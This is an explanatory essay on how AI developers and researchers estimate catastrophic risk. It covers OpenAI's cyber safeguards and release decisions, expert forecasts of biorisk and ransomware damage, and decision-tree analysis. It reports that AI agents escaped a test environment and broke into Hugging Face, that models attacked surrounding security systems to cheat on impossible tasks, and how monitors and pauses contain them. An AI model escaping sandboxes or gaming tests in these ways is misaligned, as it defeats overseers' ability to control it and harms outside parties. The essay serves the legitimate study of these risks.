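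The post reports that Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 36% chance of getting through to Astra at least once in five attempts, and an 83% chance in twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also scans conversations for abuse, so the true figures could be much lower. The release decision depends on how much all the safeguards together reduce the risk, which the test does not measure.

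To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But a model that never cheats in 100 tests could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI had modelled the test on a break-in by its own agents in July, after which it strengthened its training against that kind of behaviour. Astra's result is therefore better evidence that it won't repeat that failure than that it won't fail in a new way.

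OpenAI planned to put Astra on general release soon, but at first to give its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and then to security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese warning that the extra checks might sometimes stop legitimate work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with such work more at launch than it ultimately wanted.

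The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, spend heavily on security and restrict access. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how likely Astra was to cause severe harm, either before or after the safeguards. According to a headline in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol as Critical for cybersecurity by the middle of November. The first such rating had come eleven weeks earlier.

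### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the framework's safeguards apply at release, but in July 2026 harm occurred during testing. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of an unreleased model other than Astra. The AI agents doing the tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. California has since sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments.

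The safeguards that OpenAI used for released models at the time were not running during the break-in, though OpenAI believes, perhaps correctly, that they would have prevented it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on major training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

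*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an earlier, separate problem with staff use. OpenAI had given some employees a model built to work on its own for long periods, and the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored some access.

The company stopped work several times that summer and autumn.

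| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model for long-running tasks | Failures that its tests had missed |
| Two weeks after the July break-in | Some training of its latest models | The break-in |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that lacked the stricter controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | New safety requirements for the training environment |
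| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model got limited access to the internet |

Only the third of these pauses came from a capability threshold. Most of the others came after something had gone wrong. The drug companies also stopped drugs after bad trial results, but a failed drug trial costs the company money, while an escaped agent can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

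### Reviews before training and staff use

EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before employees can use the model, and another before release. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out. If a research model does reach the internet, the system automatically pauses it and alerts security staff. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the safety standards.

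The controls have become much faster. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity, so an agent could have continued for an hour after detection. By November, OpenAI could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI can measure that overhead fairly precisely, but it has published no comparable figure for how much the monitoring reduces risk.

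OpenAI has also begun to ask for written arguments about safety before training continues. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that every major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, should need structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases came from other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using them in decisions about developing AI models as well as deploying them.

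Developers use capability thresholds to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. They then need a safety case to show that the protection is enough. For a training run, the main claim of the safety case might be that the model can't cause serious harm outside the laboratory. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would be that the model can't leave its test environment, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it in time. The argument can include probabilities, but it doesn't have to.

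If a safety case does include probabilities, it will have to account for failures that share a cause, as when one mechanic services both pumps. Suppose the test environment fails 1 time in 100 and the monitors miss an escape 1 time in 100. The chance of both is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are independent, and a model good enough at hacking to escape may also be good enough to disable the monitors. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able to get around its technical safeguards could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

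OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of model ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. That doubt is reasonable, but it means OpenAI continues to train models without the kind of argument it says it would ideally have.

Outsiders have reached similar conclusions about where the danger now lies. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, a British policy institute, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Such tests can't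 show how a company monitors its own agents or what it lets them do.

The GovAI researchers want developers to give independent assessors the same sort of access to systems, staff and documents that employees have. In November OpenAI began a trial of this with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The GovAI researchers recommend that such assessments run continuously, that the assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months, and that they have a clear way to escalate what they find.

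## Can experts give usable probabilities of harm from an AI model?

OpenAI does not publish probabilities of harm from its models, but outside researchers have begun asking experts for such estimates and publishing them, mostly for biological attacks and cyberattacks.

### Estimates for a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), about epidemics that humans cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3% (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*).

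The researchers then asked how that figure would change if AI reached each of 13 levels of ability by early 2026. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of fixing failed laboratory experiments. For that level, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also estimated the annual risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. They put it at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. The first was that AI companies keep their models proprietary and block jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second was that governments require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By their estimates, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. An AI developer controls only the first,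 so a release board would need to know the effect of each separately.

These answers also imply that the experts thought AI was unlikely to pass the virology test soon. The 0.3% should be an average of the risk if AI passes and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the chance of each. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes, the experts can have given passing at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. This limit is approximate because medians don't combine exactly. Most of the experts did expect AI to need until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

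The experts' own figures implied that their estimate should then have moved most of the way to 1.5%. A later panel of 77 people, most of them from similar fields, still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though its question also covered outbreaks that cost more than $1tn. The second panel may have thought the test mattered less. Or people may raise their estimates when a question implies that they should, then forget the connection when the event occurs.

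*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, reaches figures of a similar size by combining historical cases, expert judgement and reference-class forecasting. It estimates that if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, the annual chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about two million deaths per epidemic, and the result depends as much on this figure as on the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the GovAI analysis, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it appears.

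### Breaking a ransomware attack into steps

A single probability for an epidemic doesn't show the reasoning behind it. The nonprofit SaferAI instead asks experts about the separate steps of an attack, much as nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown from the chances that pumps and valves will fail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one they studied most closely, a criminal group breaks into small companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom.

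The expected annual damage is the number of groups, times the attacks each makes in a year, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage from a success. The researchers estimated that without AI this would be 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8m, or about $102m a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each step, because the attackers must complete them all.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
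|---|---|
| Moving to other machines on the network | 65% |
| Collecting the data | 90% |
| Controlling the malicious software from outside | 90% |
| Encrypting systems and defeating backups | 80% |
| All other steps together, including breaking in | about 15% |
| **Whole attack** | **6.4%** |

These baseline figures came from security companies' reports and other records, and a specialist reviewed them. The researchers could also check them against estimates of actual ransom payments. If every criminal in the trade earned what the risk model implied, ransoms would total about $600m a year, compared with one industry estimate of $813m paid in 2024.

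No such check exists for the effect of AI, so the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom took part. Each expert saw a task from a hacking benchmark, such as a competition puzzle, and had to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve. The expert then estimated how likely criminals with that model would be to complete a given step, assuming they had completed the one before.

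Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those values, and their reasons. The experts then discussed their answers online, with superforecasters leading, and gave a second set of estimates.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert because someone who expects many more attacks may also expect each to do more damage, and mixing experts would lose that connection. Every expert counts equally, as in the American regulator's 1990 study of five reactors.

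Small effects also compound. Suppose AI raises the number of groups from 10 to 12, the attacks per group from 200 to 240, the chance of success from 6.4% to 8%, and the damage per successful attack from $0.8m to $0.9m. None of these rises by more than a quarter, but the expected damage doubles to $207m. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who slightly overestimates every factor will greatly overestimate the expected damage.

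The biggest gap for a release decision is the risk model's assumption that criminals can use all of the AI's abilities. The model therefore estimates the danger without safeguards, which is useful for deciding how much protection the AI needs. To estimate the risk of releasing it, the developer would have to multiply that result by the chance that criminals get past the safeguards, as Murray and colleagues suggest. The risk model also leaves out defenders' own use of AI. Both omissions make the estimated damage too high.

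### Adapting accident models to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a more general method. Assessors list the dangers systematically by going through what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect, then trace how each danger could lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the ransomware study, summarises how the method estimates likelihood. Assessors multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They choose from broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities.

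Suppose a model certainly has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it in a given year is 1 in 100, and the chance that misuse leads to mass harm is 1 in 1,000. The yearly chance of mass harm is then 1 in 100,000. If the ranges for the last two estimates each span a factor of ten, the range for the result spans a factor of 100. Giving wide ranges is an honest way to show ignorance, but they may be too wide to separate a safe release from an unsafe one.

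A second proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and its designers want the result to trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause, when it crosses a set level. But the number of probabilities grows quickly, and an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

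*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list what such methods still lack. Most existing risk models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at breaking into a network is probably also good at moving around inside it. A risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related in this way, and asking experts about every pair would exhaust them. SaferAI partly addresses this by tying several steps to the same benchmark score.

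### How much experts disagree

In the later epidemic survey, the middle half of the 77 answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Someone near the bottom of that range would consider the risk negligible, while someone near the top might want urgent action.

Averages can hide disagreement among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The panel's average estimate was a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how much individual experts disagreed or how close the average is to the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures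 as summaries of belief.

The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. Even with practical safeguards, it gave each of the 24 more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be above 70% even with safeguards. They overlap heavily, so the combined chance should be lower, but the separate figures don't show how much lower.

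"Catastrophe" also covered very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths, losses above $100bn, and the collapse of democracy worldwide. The GovAI analysis valued 10,000 deaths at about $120bn. At that rate, a million deaths would be 120 times as bad as a $100bn loss, yet either one counted as a catastrophe in this survey. An expert thinking of a huge cyberattack could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of a pandemic.

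*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier SaferAI pilot. Experts estimated how much AI would help criminals with one step of an attack on a large company, creating and deploying malicious software. They were told that criminals without AI succeed at this step 25% of the time. On average, they thought that the AI models available at the time would raise the success rate to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

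The experts worked in two groups. One of the harder puzzles had taken the fastest human team about four hours. These are the estimates for an AI model that could solve it:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. Members of Group A argued that many criminals have limited skills, so such a model would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than competition puzzles. The organisers had put colleagues in different groups, so the difference probably didn't come from their employers. Anyone who saw only one group's answers would have thought that the experts largely agreed.

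Five people is a tiny sample, and the groups had begun to differ before this puzzle. Discussion did correct some errors. On the easiest puzzle, one expert went from 75% to 30%, probably after learning that the others understood the question differently. The researchers also had to discard answers from two people who had misread the question.

More time and more people don't always settle disagreements about risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier tournament on catastrophic risks brought together 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists, and the two groups still disagreed substantially.

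An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has some reason to be less sure. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts' ranges therefore gave some indication of how reliable their answers were, but others' gave almost none.

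### What can be scored

Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens won't show which expert's estimate was right. If one expert puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, a year without an epidemic is almost equally likely under both estimates. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

Researchers can instead score forecasts of nearer events that bear on the risk. The survey of 77 people, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use the internet, and others could use both the internet and AI models from mid-2025.

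| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work but forecast least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups' ranking might be partly luck, since only 17 virologists took part. The trial was also small, with about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, so it can't rule out that AI gave some help, but it does count strongly against the forecast of 27%.

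The experts underestimated how quickly AI would do well on a written test, and overestimated how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory. Correcting only one of these errors could make a risk estimate worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI allowed people with little training to match or beat experts, but the tasks were done on a computer, so the result doesn't show how much AI would help them in a laboratory.

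After the laboratory results came out, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of answers narrowed. The forecasters had also said in advance how other results would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. Stating this in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, as it does in a drug trial.

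An AI developer could score experts' forecasts of events that happen several times a year, such as whether outside testers will defeat a safeguard within 30 days or whether the next model's score will indicate that it has reached a capability threshold. These questions can pass the clairvoyance test if the developer specifies details such as the testers, the tools and what counts as defeat. Suppose one expert gives the testers a 10% chance, another gives them 60%, and the testers succeed. The experts' squared errors are 0.81 and 0.16 respectively. If the developer asked 20 such questions about each of five models in a year, it would have 100 scored forecasts from each expert.

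The question about safeguards would also help fill a gap in the ransomware model, which has no figure for how often criminals get past safeguards. But 30 days of testing is not the same as years of attack by many people, and forecasters who do well on such questions may not do well on rare disasters. The 15 people who best forecast the laboratory trial, none of them virologists, gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small given that half the panel disagreed by a factor of 200 or more.

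### AI panels instead of human ones

A three-round survey of experts usually takes three to four months, and AI developers release models faster than that. Each expert may also charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI had the resources for a human panel on only one of its nine risk models. For the other eight, it simulated experts by prompting an AI model to answer as five different specialists.

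In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels by hiding one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asking a panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. Panels that ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for predictions that simply averaged the other scores. Without the names of the systems and the benchmark, the panels did little better than chance, which suggests that they relied on knowledge of how the AI systems compare.

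Lorenz and Fritz also reran three earlier surveys of human experts, including two by SaferAI, one of which Fritz had worked on. The simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities but differed most where the humans were least certain, such as on open-ended numbers and the distant future. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent difference to an ambiguous question. They reworded it and ran it again, which is rarely possible with a human panel, and the difference largely disappeared.

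The simulated experts' ranges were often too narrow, containing the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In SaferAI's own comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. A developer could therefore make a model look much safer by using simulated experts instead of human ones.

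Skilled people may not forecast much better than AI, despite their large lead in a widely used comparison. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a squared error of 0.135 for o3 and 0.023 for ten hired experts, but 0.023 is the experts' median error, and their mean error was 0.157. If o3's figure is a mean, as such scores normally are, the model did about as well as the experts, though the two didn't answer exactly the same questions.

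That was in July 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. They are probably now at least as good as skilled people at forecasting questions that have clear answers within months. Nobody has shown that they forecast rare disasters better than people do, or that people forecast them well.

AI panels remove most of the cost of eliciting probabilities, so a developer can repeat the exercise for every new model and test which evidence changes the answer. They don't supply the missing evidence about harm, and several copies of one AI model may make the same mistake. A developer that used its own model to judge whether to release that model would also need a second panel built on another developer's model.

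### Should there be numerical limits?

Supporters of numerical limits point to aviation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A similar limit for AI would let a regulator compare its risks with those of other industries and ask how much a safeguard reduces them. Capability thresholds don't allow this because they describe what a model can do, not how much harm is likely to follow. Numerical predictions can also be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage from cyberattacks and the damage doesn't change, the risk model needs fixing, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage would be hard to disprove.

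The comparison with aviation is only partly fair. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, which would soon expose a design far less safe than its makers had calculated. Aircraft engineers also know which parts can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed, that its abilities change quickly, and that the harm depends on how people use it. Records of past incidents often give conflicting accounts of the damage and rarely show whether AI was involved. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

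Despite those objections, Jackson and colleagues don't reject numbers. They want better risk models, with independent evaluation and institutions to keep them up to date. The SaferAI researchers who favour limits advise against using their own exact figures for decisions yet, and recommend using them to compare risks and set priorities. The remaining disagreement is over whether a number should be able to block a release by itself and, if so, how soon.

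Suppose a rule forbade any release when the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was above 0.1%. The middle half of the expert panel gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%. An expert at the low end of that range would find every model well within the limit, while one at the high end would put the risk at ten times the limit before any release. The choice of panel would decide the result, and the developer might well be choosing the panel.

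A limit on the risk that a release adds would be fairer, but the added risk is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. It is easier to defend a limit on something testers can measure, such as how often they get past a safeguard in a fixed number of attempts. Estimates of the eventual harm can then help to set that limit and show which safeguard matters most. The American nuclear regulator's risk models were most useful when it used them this way.

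## What would a release decision look like as a decision tree?

OpenAI's posts about Astra contain no decision tree, so every number in the following example is invented. Releasing a new model would earn its developer $500m. If the model is dangerous, releasing it brings a 10% chance of a disaster that costs $50bn. The developer can release the model now, hold it back for good, or test it first. Testing costs $60m because it delays the release. The test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones, and the developer holds back any model that the test flags. (A real analysis would also need a definition of "dangerous" that passes the clairvoyance test.)

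Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous. All values are in millions of dollars. A dangerous model does 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000 of harm on average, so releasing at once is worth 500 − 5,000q. Holding back is worth 0. If the developer tests first, a safe model passes nine times in ten and earns 500, for an average of 450. A dangerous model passes one time in five, and releasing it is worth 500 − 5,000 = −4,500, for an average of −900. After subtracting 60 for testing, the option to test first is worth 450(1 − q) − 900q − 60 = 390 − 1,350q.

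If q is 5%, the branch of the tree that starts with the test has four endings:

| Ending | Chance | Value ($m) | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes, released | 85.5% | 440 | 376.2 |
| Safe, flagged, held back | 9.5% | −60 | −5.7 |
| Dangerous, flagged, held back | 4% | −60 | −2.4 |
| Dangerous, passes, released | 1% | −4,560 | −45.6 |
| **Test first** | | | **322.5** |

Releasing at once is worth only 250, so the developer should test first. It should hold back any model the test flags, even though about 70% of those models will be safe, because the other 30% will be dangerous and releasing a flagged model would lose almost $1bn on average.

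### What the board needs to know

The break-even probability is the value of q at which two options are equally good. Releasing and testing are equal when 500 − 5,000q = 390 − 1,350q, which gives q = 3%. Testing and holding back are equal at 29%. The developer should release below 3%, test between 3% and 29%, and hold back above that.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now ($m) | Test first ($m) | Best option |
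|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 376.5 | Release |
| 4% | 300 | 336 | Test |
| 5% | 250 | 322.5 | Test |
| 20% | −500 | 120 | Test |
| 40% | −1,500 | −150 | Hold back |

Suppose one expert puts q at 1% and another at 4%. Those estimates lead to different decisions, so the board has a reason to find out why they differ. Estimates of 5% and 20% also differ by a factor of four, but both lead to testing, so the board doesn't need to settle the disagreement.

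Following the wrong expert also costs little in some cases. If the board follows the expert who estimates 1% and the true figure is 4%, releasing at once leaves it $36m worse off than testing would, but if the true figure is 20%, the loss is $620m.

Testing is the best choice over a wide range, but the top of that range is only about ten times the bottom. The middle half of the experts' estimates of epidemic risk spanned a factor of 200. A panel that disagreed that much would probably include people on both sides of a break-even point.

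The break-even points also depend on how much the disaster would cost. At $500bn instead of $50bn, the developer should release without testing only when q is below about 0.3%, and hold back when q is above about 4%. An expert who is sure that q is 5% would then advise holding back instead of testing.

### Whose losses count

These calculations assume the developer pays for the whole disaster, but it would probably pay for only part. A company with $5bn can't pay for $50bn of damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that when a model makes cyberattacks easier, the costs fall mainly on the victims and on institutions, not on the developer or its customers.

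Suppose that the developer bears a tenth of the harm. Releasing a model that is certainly dangerous then costs it $500m on average, exactly what the release earns. If the chance of danger is any lower, the release makes a profit on average. No test result can make holding the model back more profitable than releasing it, so the test is worth nothing to the developer, which would lose $60m by running it.

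At q = 20%, releasing at once is worth $400m to the developer, but −$500m if the victims' losses are included. Experts could spend months refining the 20% estimate without changing what the developer wants to do. The board therefore has to decide whose losses to count before it asks anyone for a probability.

A modest increase in the developer's share of the harm would not be enough to make testing its better choice. If it bears a share s of the harm and q is 5%, releasing without testing is worth 500 − 250s and testing is worth 372.5 − 50s. The developer gains from testing only if s is above about 64%, so it would still be better off skipping the test under a law that made it pay for half the damage.

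Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory's payoff this way, as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds that when outsiders bear some of the losses from security breaches, companies deploy AI at least as widely as is best for society, and often more widely.

A developer can also hold back too much. Commey notes that restricting access protects subscription revenue, and that a developer may ignore what outsiders would have done with the model, such as finding and fixing security flaws. If customers gained $1bn from the release, on top of the developer's $500m, and lost nothing from the delay, the threshold below which the developer should release without testing would rise from 3% to about 7%. The $1bn doesn't appear in the company's accounts, so it could easily be left out of the tree.

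### Releasing in stages

OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group first. To add this option to the tree, suppose that a limited release costs $40m in delayed sales and that a dangerous model does a tenth of its harm during that stage. Half the time, the developer notices the danger and withdraws the model. The other half, it releases the model fully, which does the remaining nine-tenths. Releasing in stages is then worth 460 − 3,000q. It is the best option when q is between 2% and about 4%, where the risk is too high for a full release but too low to justify the test.

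Testing and releasing in stages are two ways to learn, which *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls learning by waiting and learning by doing. Testing delays the benefits, while releasing in stages can cause irreversible harm. Releasing slowly has option value because a developer that has released little can still stop if bad news arrives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) similarly concludes that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about its harm. If the harm grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

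The $460m depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends widening access gradually before publishing weights, so that the developer can watch for misuse while it still controls the model.

Developers can also choose who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a contest between attackers who exploit software flaws and defenders who patch them. Attackers have fewer steps to complete, so giving both sides a better model at the same time raises the number of attacks and barely helps the defenders. Withholding the model from both sides gives defenders no advantage either. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-week head start for defenders reduced the frequency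 of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

The 24 weeks is only an illustration, because Landolt and colleagues got the success rates for each step from a panel of simulated experts and picked a cost of delay from the range in which a limited head start is best. Mozilla's experience is better evidence that a head start is useful. The company, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws before the model's public release.

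A head start only helps if defenders finish their work before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers take about a year on average to get one, with the same chance each day. If the developer allows a six-month head start and defenders need three months on average, they have a 74% chance of finishing in time. If they need a year on average, a one-year head start gives them about a 44% chance.

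### What rivals do

In the tree, holding the model back has a value of zero, which assumes that nobody else would release anything similar. But the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Commey, reported in July 2026 that the leading models with published weights performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding a model back may therefore delay a danger by months instead of preventing it.

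Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival's model would cause the same disaster anyway. Its own release then adds only a fifth of the harm and is worth 500 − 1,000q, so it should release without testing if q is below about 24%, compared with 3% before. If the rival reasons the same way, both companies release untested models, each justifying its decision by what it expects the other to do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that counting rivals' expected models in the baseline could have this effect, and call for a clearly defined baseline. A developer can avoid the problem by calculating the harm as if its rivals will hold back too, though this may cost it sales.

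The risk of its own destruction may not make a company delay a release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe ruins the company that deploys first and the one that follows equally. The loss is the same either way, so it cancels out when a company compares deploying first with following. A financial penalty that falls only on the company that deployed an unsafe system does not cancel out, and in the model a larger penalty makes each company wait longer.

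Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of ignoring other people's losses. In the model, three companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing competition for the prize would close more than 90% of this gap in risk, even if each company still counted only its own losses. Competition accounts for 65% of the gap when its effect is averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

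Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. With a starting risk of 25%, the average share due to competition falls to 44%. The more robust finding is that one company slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow only part of the way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from a laboratory game, in which human players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

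### Harm that money can't repair

Expected value treats a 1% chance of losing $50bn as equivalent to losing $500m for certain. This is reasonable for a loss a country can recover from, but less so for one it can't. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. For a country of 300 million people, that is $30tn. At the same rate, a $500m profit would justify at most about a 1 in 6 million chance of killing everyone in the country.

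The answer depends heavily on the utility curve, which most oil companies never used. In slides on the economics of AI, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster growth. With one common curve, the acceptable risk is 33%. With curves that are more averse to risk, it is 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would be about 25% even with a more cautious curve. This disagreement is about values, so better probability elicitation can't settle it.

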